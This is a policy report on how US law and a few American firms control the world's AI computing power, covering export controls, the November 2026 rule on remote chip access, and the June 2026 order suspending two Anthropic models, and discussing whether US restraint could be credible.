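# Governing AI computing power held by a few American firms: state control, voluntary restraint and international legitimacy

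## What AI compute is and who holds it

AI compute is the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of it is in the United States, and five American companies own about 71% of the world's stock. US law applies to those companies at home and, in many cases, abroad, so the US government can largely decide who else may use hardware that every advanced AI system needs.

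Compute governance concerns who may have this hardware, on what terms, and who sets those terms. It includes promises between states, proposals for international bodies, and national law, especially export controls, which require government permission to transfer goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. The subject is new, but one state has at times controlled something others depended on, such as a canal, a satellite navigation system or the internet's naming system.

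### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor specialised for doing huge numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, gives the leading examples as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Nvidia's H100, its flagship of 2022, cost $34,000 at release. One chip at full load uses roughly a kilowatt, comparable to a microwave oven, and leading projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. A data centre supplies their power and cooling, and the fast links that let thousands of them work on one job.

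Developers use the chips in two phases, which *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) calls development and deployment. The part of development that uses the most computation is training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data through an enormous number of arithmetic operations. In deployment, the developer runs many copies of the finished model to answer requests, which engineers call inference. Answering one request takes far less computation than a training run, but the total grows with every request. A country that loses access to training hardware can no longer build large new models, and if it loses inference hardware, services that already run on a model slow down or stop.

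Sastry and colleagues argue for governing AI through compute because chips, unlike data, algorithms and trained models, are not easy to copy. An owner can physically exclude others from a chip, large computing sites are easy to detect, capacity is easy to measure, and a handful of firms dominate several steps of chip production. They also concede that some specialised systems do impressive things with far less compute than the largest models, so denying a country hardware would not shut it out of AI altogether. They count concentration of power among the risks of governing AI this way.

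Because chips differ so much in performance, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses different chips as a number of H100s of the same total performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* sets out the conversion:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. American export rules set their thresholds by a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Both measures are theoretical ratings that leave out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal in practice, so they can miss much of the growth in what chips can do. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in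 November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year while rated compute grew 2.6-fold.

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps only 12 to 16 million were running, because installation takes weeks or months.

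### From chip design to user

Nvidia designed over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design most of the rest. Most of these companies own no chip factories and send their designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest circuits. It also depends on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive part of an AI chip.

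Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks three inputs it treats as critical: advanced silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory, and the packaging that joins the two. Memory was perhaps the scarcest in late 2025. Huawei, which American controls cut off from TSMC, uses a separate manufacturing chain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei's 2026 output, measured in computing power, will be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

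The finished chips go to data centre owners. The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, the companies that own the most data centre capacity: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. They use some of the chips to run their own products, including the systems that choose which advertisements and posts users see. All except Meta, which has no cloud business, also rent chips to AI developers and other customers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, and Epoch tentatively estimates that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025.

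Several companies can stand between a cluster's owner and the AI developer that uses it. Notes in a 2025 list of clusters compiled by Epoch AI describe an expected arrangement for one large site in Abilene, Texas, in which Oracle leases the cluster, Microsoft leases it from Oracle, and OpenAI rents it from Microsoft. The end user, who may be a hospital or a ministry on another continent, comes after OpenAI in this chain.

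Nearly every link in the AI compute supply chain is a possible chokepoint, a place where one actor can deny others access. Several are outside the United States. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea each host a step that nobody can quickly replace. The United States' strengths are chip design and the ownership and operation of data centres.

### Where the chips stand, who owns them, whose law applies

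People who say that the United States "has" most of the world's compute may mean that companies headquartered there hold it, that it is located on US territory, or that the US government controls it. The first two can differ widely. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) counts nine positions in the AI supply chain held by companies headquartered in Switzerland, but only one on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither headquarters nor location alone establishes government control.

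The most widely used figure for where AI compute is located comes from Epoch AI's cluster list. In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters (large groups of linked AI chips), and China had 15%. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a second estimate based on customs records. Almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so its customs records show where they go next, according to the Taipei news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). By this method, an estimated 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

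The American share of new compute is rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays the same data, puts it at 60% to 63% a year for 2022 to 2024, 72% for 2025 and 78% for the first half of 2026. Recent purchases matter most because the capacity sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and older chips stop being used for the most advanced work. Epoch found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. A state that lost access to new chips today would keep its old ones but fall behind over a few years.

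Ownership by company is even more concentrated. The five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter. These estimates come from company disclosures and analysts' reports, and they may count a data centre that a technology company shares with outside investors as wholly the company's own. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts the five companies' capital spending at $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier.

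The third measure bears most directly on state power and is the hardest to get. A government can claim authority over a data centre because the building stands on its territory, or because the company that operates it is one of its nationals. To find out how often the second ground would apply, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected data on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. They asked an AI search tool the same question about "sovereign compute projects" for each of 193 countries, searched further by hand where it returned nothing clear, and reviewed every entry themselves. The projects they found by the third quarter of 2024, when collection ended, were in 123 countries and worth $360 billion in total. For each project they recorded the operator, meaning the company that runs the site or provides cloud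 services from it. Because few projects disclose their chips, they used investment value as a proxy for computing capacity.

American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of value was 56%. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5% of the total value, most of it inside China, and domestic operators accounted for 11%. A government can therefore pay for a data centre on its own soil and call it sovereign while a foreign company runs the machines.

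The main weakness of this estimate is that no operator was known for 36% of the value. The American companies' share could be anywhere from 48%, if they run none of that portion, to 84%, if they run all of it. Coverage of China is also limited, and searching for "sovereign" projects may have skewed the results, since it is likely to find sites that a government announced and miss ordinary commercial ones.

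Richardson and colleagues combined their result with an estimate from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54% of the world's capacity in hyperscale (very large) data centres is in the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% suggests that American law could reach about 76% of world capacity. Synergy's figure does not separate out AI chips, though, and Epoch's data place a larger share of those, 72%, in the United States. Using Epoch's share raises the total to 85%, or about 81% if American law cannot reach any of China's tenth. These figures are imprecise, but they all indicate that American law reaches further than American territory, by at least several percentage points of the world's compute.

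Legal authority over a site does not guarantee control of it. The host country may also claim authority, and Richardson and colleagues note that actual control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between the governments. They also found American-designed chips in every AI project that disclosed its chips. Export rules on those chips give the US government a second means of control, which extends to sites that no American company operates.

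### Why published shares disagree

Estimates of China's share differ partly because they count different things. China has received 18% of the world's AI chips by number since 2022 but only about 10% of the computing power, because its chips are weaker on average. The estimates of 15% for May 2025 and 10% for October 2026 don't show that China's share fell, because the first is based on a list of known clusters and the second on several years of deliveries added together.

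Data on Chinese compute are poor. The Federal Reserve (2026), which charted Epoch AI's data on clusters, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. Epoch's ownership estimates also leave out smuggled chips. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of the country's total.

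Counts that mix planned sites with working ones can be much more misleading. Epoch's 2025 cluster list includes a second phase of a campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for 2030, at a very rough 20 million H100-equivalents, which equals all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Adding such entries to the running total makes the United Arab Emirates look like a leading holder of compute, based on capacity that has only been announced. The Federal Reserve charts planned clusters separately for this or a similar reason, but the review of 775 projects does not, so its shares include planned clusters as well as working ones.

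A customer in one country can rent the use of chips located in another. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented foreign hardware supplies two-fifths of China's AI compute, a channel that an American rule of November 2026 is meant to cap. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the share lower. It estimates that Chinese users have access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, of which about 1 million, or a little over a fifth, are rented abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. By either estimate, counting chips by location understates how much compute China can use. It also understates China's exposure to being cut off, because a provider can end a lease far more easily than anyone can take back a chip.

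### Dominance, restraint and legitimacy

In this report, a dominant state is one whose law reaches the owners or suppliers of most of a resource that other states need. For AI compute, that is the United States. A dependent state is one that relies on a resource another state can cut off. Britain, India and Kenya are dependent to different degrees, and even China is partly dependent, because it makes its own chips but rents and smuggles many more.

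Restraint is a dominant state's voluntary limit on control that it has. For example, a state that could cut others off may bind itself not to, or to do so only on stated grounds. If it lacked that ability, leaving others alone would not be restraint, because it would give nothing up. Others may still have reason to doubt the promise, since the state usually keeps the means to break it.

Legitimacy can mean the right to govern (the normative sense) or the belief, among those governed, that this right exists (the sociological sense). A government can have one without the other. Washington might allocate chips by rules that an impartial judge would call fair and still be distrusted by governments that had no part in writing them. Other governments might also trust Washington out of habit or old alliance, even if its conduct does not justify that trust.

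Governments' behaviour is weak evidence for either sense. A government that hires an American operator may think American control is rightful, or it may have found nobody else who could deliver a working data centre on time. About half of the recorded investment outside the United States is in American hands, and few rivals can offer the same hardware, so we would expect dependent states to acquiesce whatever they believed.

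When one state can deny others a resource they need, voluntary restraint is the easiest way for it to seek their acceptance, because it requires no treaty or transfer of ownership. But dependent states have to judge whether a limit that Washington sets for itself would still protect them if Washington no longer wanted to keep it.

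## How US law turns company hardware into state control

Private companies own most of the AI compute that American law reaches. The US government controls it by giving orders to the firms that design, ship, house or run the hardware. Most of these orders rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The CLOUD Act, also passed in 2018, lets investigators demand data that providers under US jurisdiction store abroad.

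| Lever | Who receives the order | What it can stop or obtain | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Chip sellers and shippers | New deliveries of chips and servers | As soon as a rule or private letter takes effect |
| Foreign direct product rule | Foreign manufacturers and resellers | Deliveries of chips made outside the United States | As soon as a rule or private letter takes effect |
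| End-use control | Data centre operators and their suppliers | The renting out of chips already installed | At once for new services; 90 days for existing ones under the rule of November 2026 |
| Order to a model developer | The company that runs the model | Use of a finished model | The same day, in June 2026 |
| CLOUD Act demand | Cloud and communications providers | Stored data in any country | By the date on the warrant or order, unless the provider contests it |

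### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how ordinary commerce can give a state this kind of power. Firms build international networks to save money, and newcomers tend to connect to the hubs that already have the most connections, so after some years a few hubs carry most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can gather the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also deny others access to the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

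One of Farrell and Newman's main cases is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange cross-border payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's records of transfers. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. Farrell and Newman add that a state needs both a hub on its territory and laws and agencies that can compel the firms. They argue that the United States used its internet companies mostly for surveillance because its domestic institutions gave it much less power to cut other countries off.

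Compute fits this account imperfectly. A bank needs SWIFT for every new message, whereas an installed chip keeps working without the seller, so a halt in sales hurts buyers slowly. Rented chips and developer-hosted models are much more like SWIFT. American rules started with chip sales in 2022 and extended to rental and models by late 2026.

### Licences for chip exports

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first required licences for sending advanced AI chips to China. It expanded these controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The seller must apply to BIS and wait for an answer before shipping.

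How BIS decides license applications matters as much as who has to apply, and the executive can turn a near-ban into a managed trade, or reverse the change, without asking Congress. In 2022 BIS's policy was to presume refusal for China, according to Lawfare's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*. By January 2026, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, BIS had moved to case-by-case review, with conditions, for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100. That November, President Trump suggested on television that the US could let China buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported.

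BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that the seller needs a licence if the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even when the chips go to a third country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) traces this requirement to November 2023. The same rule applies if the headquarters is in Macau or any country under a US arms embargo (group D:5 in the regulations). Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries in all, including Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

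BIS can restrict exports without writing a public rule by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which says that the company now needs a licence for particular goods or customers. The government does not publish these letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes them as fairly regular in the chip trade with China and often followed by public restrictions. For a state that depends on US hardware, they are the least predictable form of export control, because its companies may learn of the order only when a shipment fails to arrive.

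### Chips made outside the United States

The foreign direct product rule extends American law to chips made in Taiwan, which it would not normally cover. The rule gives the US jurisdiction over a foreign-made chip if its maker used certain American technology or software, or American production equipment, even for part of the work. All chip factories use some American equipment, so in Lawfare's reading every advanced AI chip in the world is subject to US controls.

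Suppose TSMC makes a chip in Taiwan, a firm in Singapore builds it into a server, and a Thai dealer offers the server to a buyer in Shanghai. No American took part in the sale, but the dealer still needs a US licence. BIS kept the worldwide version of the rule in November 2026, and a chip under its jurisdiction remains so after a foreign company builds it into a board or server (National Law Review, 2026). A dealer who ignores the requirement risks losing all access to American technology, which would be worse than a fine for most firms in this trade.

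The reach of US law is weaker where other countries make good substitutes. The 2022 controls on chipmaking machines mainly restricted American suppliers, and Lawfare estimated that Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASM International in the Netherlands could produce replacement tools within months. Washington therefore needed the Japanese and Dutch governments to adopt similar controls.

The rule of November 2026 also tightened control over foreign chip designers. Factories must now presume that many advanced chips are for data centres, and need a licence to deliver them unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorised". Only designers headquartered in Taiwan or in two groups of favoured countries can qualify. The law firm Holland & Knight points out in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) that this excludes Israeli designers, who face immediate disruption unless they already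 have approval.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could usually rent them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told NPR that companies in places such as Southeast Asia could buy the chips legally and rent them to Chinese firms (Pak, *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, 2026). *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear regularly on lists of the ten largest importers of AI chips.

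BIS announced an interim final rule on 15 November 2026. According to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) An interim final rule binds companies before the public has commented on it. This one took effect on 19 November, with comments open until 19 January 2027.

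The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the site gives companies from the embargoed countries or Macau access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the total processing performance of all the chips involved. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and multiplying by the bit length of 8 gives a rating near 15,800. The threshold in H100s is therefore:

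12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Press accounts give other figures. TechCrunch estimated the limit at about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* put it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The two figures agree if VOA meant chips rated near 36,000 TPP, roughly the rating of the Blackwell generation.

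By industry standards, 760 chips is very few. At the H100's release price, they would have cost about $26 million. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), calls the threshold notably low. It adds that the limit for licence-free low-volume orders would have been more than twice as high under the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the new rule formally repeals.

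BIS counts only the capacity that companies from the embargoed countries can use. A data centre with 50,000 H100s could let Chinese customers use 700 of them, about 11 million TPP, and stay below the limit. But BIS also adds up capacity across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as one system, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large contract among them. If the operator offered the same customers another 100 H100s at a linked site, the total would be about 12.6 million TPP and the operator would need a licence.

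According to Holland & Knight, the requirement also applies to a customer from a country without an embargo if that customer is training models for a Chinese company or supplying models to one. A European AI developer that rents chips in Thailand and sells its service in China could put its cloud provider over the threshold.

#### Orders that follow the chip

Older export rules applied mainly when goods moved. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now treats a change in how a chip is used as a "transfer (in-country)", the legal term for handing controlled goods to someone else within the same foreign country. An operator that lawfully bought chips to serve local customers needs permission before renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese customers, even if the chips stay where they are. The requirement applies to whoever holds the chips, even if they had no part in importing them.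 Data centres that American companies run abroad are not exempt.

Suppliers must obtain records of the data centre's checks on its own clients, including whether anyone from an embargoed country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. That puts the burden on operators who may not have the information. *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes a Malaysian analyst, Royce Tan, who says that confidentiality agreements bind most operators and that those supplying only the building and power may not see who ultimately uses the machines.

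Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) quotes the provision as a choice between obtaining a licence and facing "future export restrictions". This unusual penalty lets BIS threaten to withhold the next generation of chips from foreign operators, instead of having to shut down the hardware they already have.

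The data centre control exempts systems that only rank or suggest products and content, such as those of online shops and social media companies. The exemption does not cover any system that generates new content, and the supplier must report each arrangement to BIS.

#### The added destinations

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. BIS cites a higher risk that buyers there will pass chips on to prohibited users, and it can add countries to the list. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, where only transactions among preapproved entities are exempt. BIS will review applications case by case and consider how well each country enforces export controls and works with American officials.

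Recipients with American headquarters or parents need no licence in the five countries, provided that the supplier reports each month what it sent and where. A reasonable security argument supports this exemption, since BIS can inspect and punish an American company more easily than a Malaysian one. The exemption also makes an American operator the quickest route to new chips in those countries, because a local company that wants to run its own data centre has to wait for a licence.

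### The dispute over legal authority

Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) power over the export of goods, software and technology, but it is much less clear whether that includes renting out computing power. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It then backed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over cloud access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. The law firm WilmerHale read BIS's support for the bill as a sign that officials thought they needed a new statute, and concluded that the authority for parts of the rule is uncertain.

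BIS gets around this by regulating the chip. If a new use of the hardware counts as a transfer, BIS can require a licence for the hardware under the old statute. The argument is plausible when an operator hands a whole cluster to a Chinese tenant. It is less plausible when the operator keeps the machines and sells time on them to dozens of customers, because on any ordinary reading nobody has transferred a chip.

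Since 2023, BIS rules have required a licence to export chips "for an entity" from China. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS says this phrase always covered chips whose main remote user was a Chinese company with more than half of the computing capacity. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions "significant but contestable". An operator in Johor or Singapore that followed the earlier advice on cloud services may now learn that BIS considers its main contract to have been a violation from the start.

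BIS's decisions under the Export Control Reform Act are hard to challenge in court, because the Act exempts them from the usual requirement of public comment and from ordinary judicial review of agency action. Challengers can still bring narrower claims, for example that BIS plainly exceeded the statute or violated the constitution. But a foreign operator that depends on BIS for its next licence has little reason to sue.

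### Reactions to the rule

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) carried a commerce ministry statement threatening countermeasures if Washington persisted. China also controls a chokepoint, its exports of rare earths and other minerals that American manufacturers need. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire. When Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, however, neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's published account mentioned chips.

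Malaysia complied with the American restrictions. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators on 18 November to follow them and promised to inform all 117 approved projects once he knew the details, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. A week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply". The bank CIMB estimated that in a worst case, with six months of disruption to data centres and delays to a quarter of construction, the rule could take 0.19 percentage points off Malaysia's growth in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The economy had grown 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026, so the loss would be manageable, and defying Washington could have cost Malaysia far more.

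The rule had support in Congress, including from John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China. The government was divided. BIS took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Rush Doshi, an official in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the controversy surrounding Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before. If he is right, a controversy at an American company led within days to a new licensing system for Brazil and Thailand.

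### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

Five months earlier, the government had used export controls to order the American AI developer Anthropic to suspend access to two of its advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for anyone who was not a US national. The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it was disabling both models for all customers. A company that serves people over the internet may know a customer's billing address but rarely knows the user's citizenship, so a total shutdown was probably the only way to comply immediately.

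The government did not publish the order or its reasons, and most of what the public knew came from Anthropic. The company said that the order cited "national security authorities" and that officials were concerned about reported methods for jailbreaking the models, or getting past their safeguards against misuse. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models.

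Just Security concluded that the legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act, partly because press reports named the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as the sender of the letter. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had used such letters before, but for particular buyers of chips and equipment. An order covering every foreigner, for a product that no export control had covered the day before, was unprecedented. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, which led some observers to suspect that the government had singled the company out.

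Access later returned, but at the time of the shutdown the department had not said publicly what Anthropic had to fix. Just Security urged it to explain the threat, how to remove it, and whether other developers faced the same treatment. Without this information, a hospital in Nairobi or a bank in Frankfurt that relied on either model could not judge whether to wait a day or rebuild its systems around another supplier.

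#### Losing a model and losing compute

Cutting off access to a model takes effect faster than cutting off chips, but customers can recover from it more easily. They can switch to another developer's model or run an open-weight model, whose files the developer has published, on their own hardware. Switching costs money and may give worse results, but their data centres still work. Without chips, a country cannot run even open-weight models, and another seller of comparable hardware is hard to find.

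A country's exposure depends on how it gets its AI. If its ministries use American models through an American cloud, one order to the developer or the cloud company can interrupt their access the same day. If they run open models on chips in a national data centre, an order like the one in June 2026 would not affect them, though they will still need the US government's permission to get the next generation of hardware.

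The rule of November 2026 deleted the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, the numerical files that make up a trained model. This gives foreign users of American models less protection than it might seem to, because in June a private letter was enough to restrict those two models even though no public control on them was being enforced.

### Compelled disclosure under the CLOUD Act

The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act ended a dispute that began in 2013, when Microsoft refused to hand over a customer's emails because it stored them in Ireland. The case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress passed the act in March 2018. A provider of communications or remote computing services must now disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States. For an AI service, this could include prompts, uploaded files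 and stored answers.

Under the Act, officials seeking data on foreign servers need legal process in an investigation. For the contents of stored communications, this generally means a warrant from a judge who has found probable cause. The provider has 14 days to ask a court to set the demand aside if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States and disclosure would break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the Act. Britain and Australia have such agreements. If disclosure would break another country's law, a court may still weigh the conflict, but the provider has no equivalent statutory right. A court can also forbid the provider to tell the customer about the demand.

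American export rules apply to Nvidia chips even in a data centre that a French company owns and runs, but the chips alone do not bring the data there under the CLOUD Act, which applies to the provider. If an American company ran the same data centre, the data would come under the Act. This difference matters for a good deal of the compute that governments call sovereign, because American firms operated almost half, by value, of the projects outside the United States that Richardson and colleagues counted. Customers can protect stored files by encrypting them and keeping the keys, but this is harder for AI work because the chips normally have to process unencrypted data.

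In Farrell and Newman's terms, the CLOUD Act is a panopticon power because it obtains information rather than cutting anyone off. The export rules now produce information too. Suppliers must report monthly on shipments to American companies in the five countries and keep records of who is behind a foreign data centre's customers. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reported that on 1 December 2026 the Malaysian trade minister told parliament he had asked Washington for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips into Malaysia. His officials lacked the records they needed to enforce the American rules, and he evidently expected Washington to have better ones.

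### The security case

BIS has defended the controls by arguing that advanced computing can help an adversary design weapons and improve military decisions, a case it restated in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The same chip can rank videos or simulate a warhead, so a buyer's stated purpose offers little assurance. If the United States is right to refuse to sell arms to the countries concerned, as it already does, it also has a good reason to withhold hardware that would help them build or direct those arms.

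Controls on chip rental follow from the same premise. A Chinese developer renting 10,000 chips in Malaysia can train much the same model as one with 10,000 chips in Shenzhen, so a ban on shipments alone would mostly change where the training happens. The amount of smuggling is a reason not to rely on buyers' promises. Acting without allies was also defensible in 2022, because no other country controlled the export of these chips and waiting for an agreement would have left them on sale.

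But a ban on rental also gives up some control, because rented chips stay outside China, where a provider can end the lease. Customers who lose them also have more reason to buy from Chinese manufacturers. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak that the rule would slow innovation at Chinese AI firms and was "great news" for Chinese chipmakers. According to Triolo, those chipmakers have not kept up with demand, but this could start to change in 2027. The ban's security benefit will therefore shrink as Chinese chips improve.

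Other governments also have to ask whether security is the only motive. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) found that between 2025 and mid-2026 Washington increasingly used export controls, once mainly a national security measure, as a tool of foreign policy. Selling H200s to China while restricting Blackwells could be a security policy meant to keep China a generation behind, but it is equally consistent with bargaining over tariffs and minerals. A government in Jakarta or Brasília sees only the licence decision and cannot reliably tell which motive produced it.

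## When a promise of restraint can be believed

A government such as Indonesia's or Brazil's would have less need to guess at American motives if it could rely on a US promise of access to computing power. Political scientists call such a promise a credible commitment, which others believe because breaking it would be impossible for the state that made it or would harm that state. Most of the theory comes from the study of wars, alliances and international organisations, so some of it applies poorly to computing power.

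### Why a strong state might bind itself

*After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) examines what the winners of major wars did with their new power in 1815, 1919 and 1945. A winner can dominate weaker states, abandon them, or try to build an order that they will accept. To build that order, it has to calm their fears that it will dominate or abandon them.

Ikenberry's answer is a bargain made through institutions. The leading state accepts rules that limit how it uses its power. In return, weaker states commit themselves to an order that suits the leader and will probably keep suiting it for years. Ikenberry compares this to a constitution, under which the loser of an election accepts defeat because the winner cannot use one victory to take everything. A weaker state can accept American leadership for the same reason, if the institutions actually limit what Washington gains from being strong.

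A large gap in power makes the bargain more likely, because the leader has more to offer and the others have more to fear. Democracy also helps, because outsiders can see how decisions are made and lobby to change them. In 1815 a proposed general security guarantee failed mainly because undemocratic states such as Tsar Alexander's Russia, one of Britain's partners, could not make binding commitments. After 1945 the United States led the creation of the Bretton Woods financial institutions, the United Nations and NATO. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Europe and Japan did not turn against the United States, even though its lead over its nearest rival was the largest in three centuries. Ikenberry takes this as evidence that the bargain had worked.

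The gap in power over compute is large, but the openness that Ikenberry credits with making restraint believable is much weaker in export control. Foreign governments had nothing to read and nobody to lobby before the June 2026 order took Anthropic's models offline.

The promise a state wants also depends on whether it fears domination or abandonment. A state that fears domination wants Washington to promise not to use chips as a threat. A promise never to cut anyone off would not be enough for a state that fears abandonment, because in a shortage Nvidia could still sell its whole output to American buyers. That state wants a promise that it will get chips even then.

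### The realist reply

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power, doubt that institutions can effectively limit the most powerful state. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's account of restraint but shared this doubt. Jervis, Nau and Schweller continued the argument a year later in *Institutionalized Disagreement*. Schweller argues that institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states". An institution that the United States controls can bind smaller members but not the United States, while one it does not control is too weak to bind so powerful a state. He thinks Europe and Japan stayed loyal because they already trusted American intentions, and that this trust made the institutions last. The calm after the Cold War fits both his explanation and Ikenberry's, so it cannot show which is right.

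Robert Jervis conceded that institutions are too weak to stop a major power once its leaders have decided to break the rules. He argued that they work earlier, by changing what leaders want and what means they have. Officials get used to cooperating in certain ways, and interest groups come to depend on the arrangement. As an example of limited means, Jervis noted that armies that had neglected chemical weapons between the wars gave their leaders little to use in the Second World War. The equivalent for compute would be if Washington had never developed a way to cut customers off. But the Bureau of Industry and Security already has licences, reporting rules and a legal theory that extends its authority to chips installed abroad, so much of the chance for that kind of restraint has gone.

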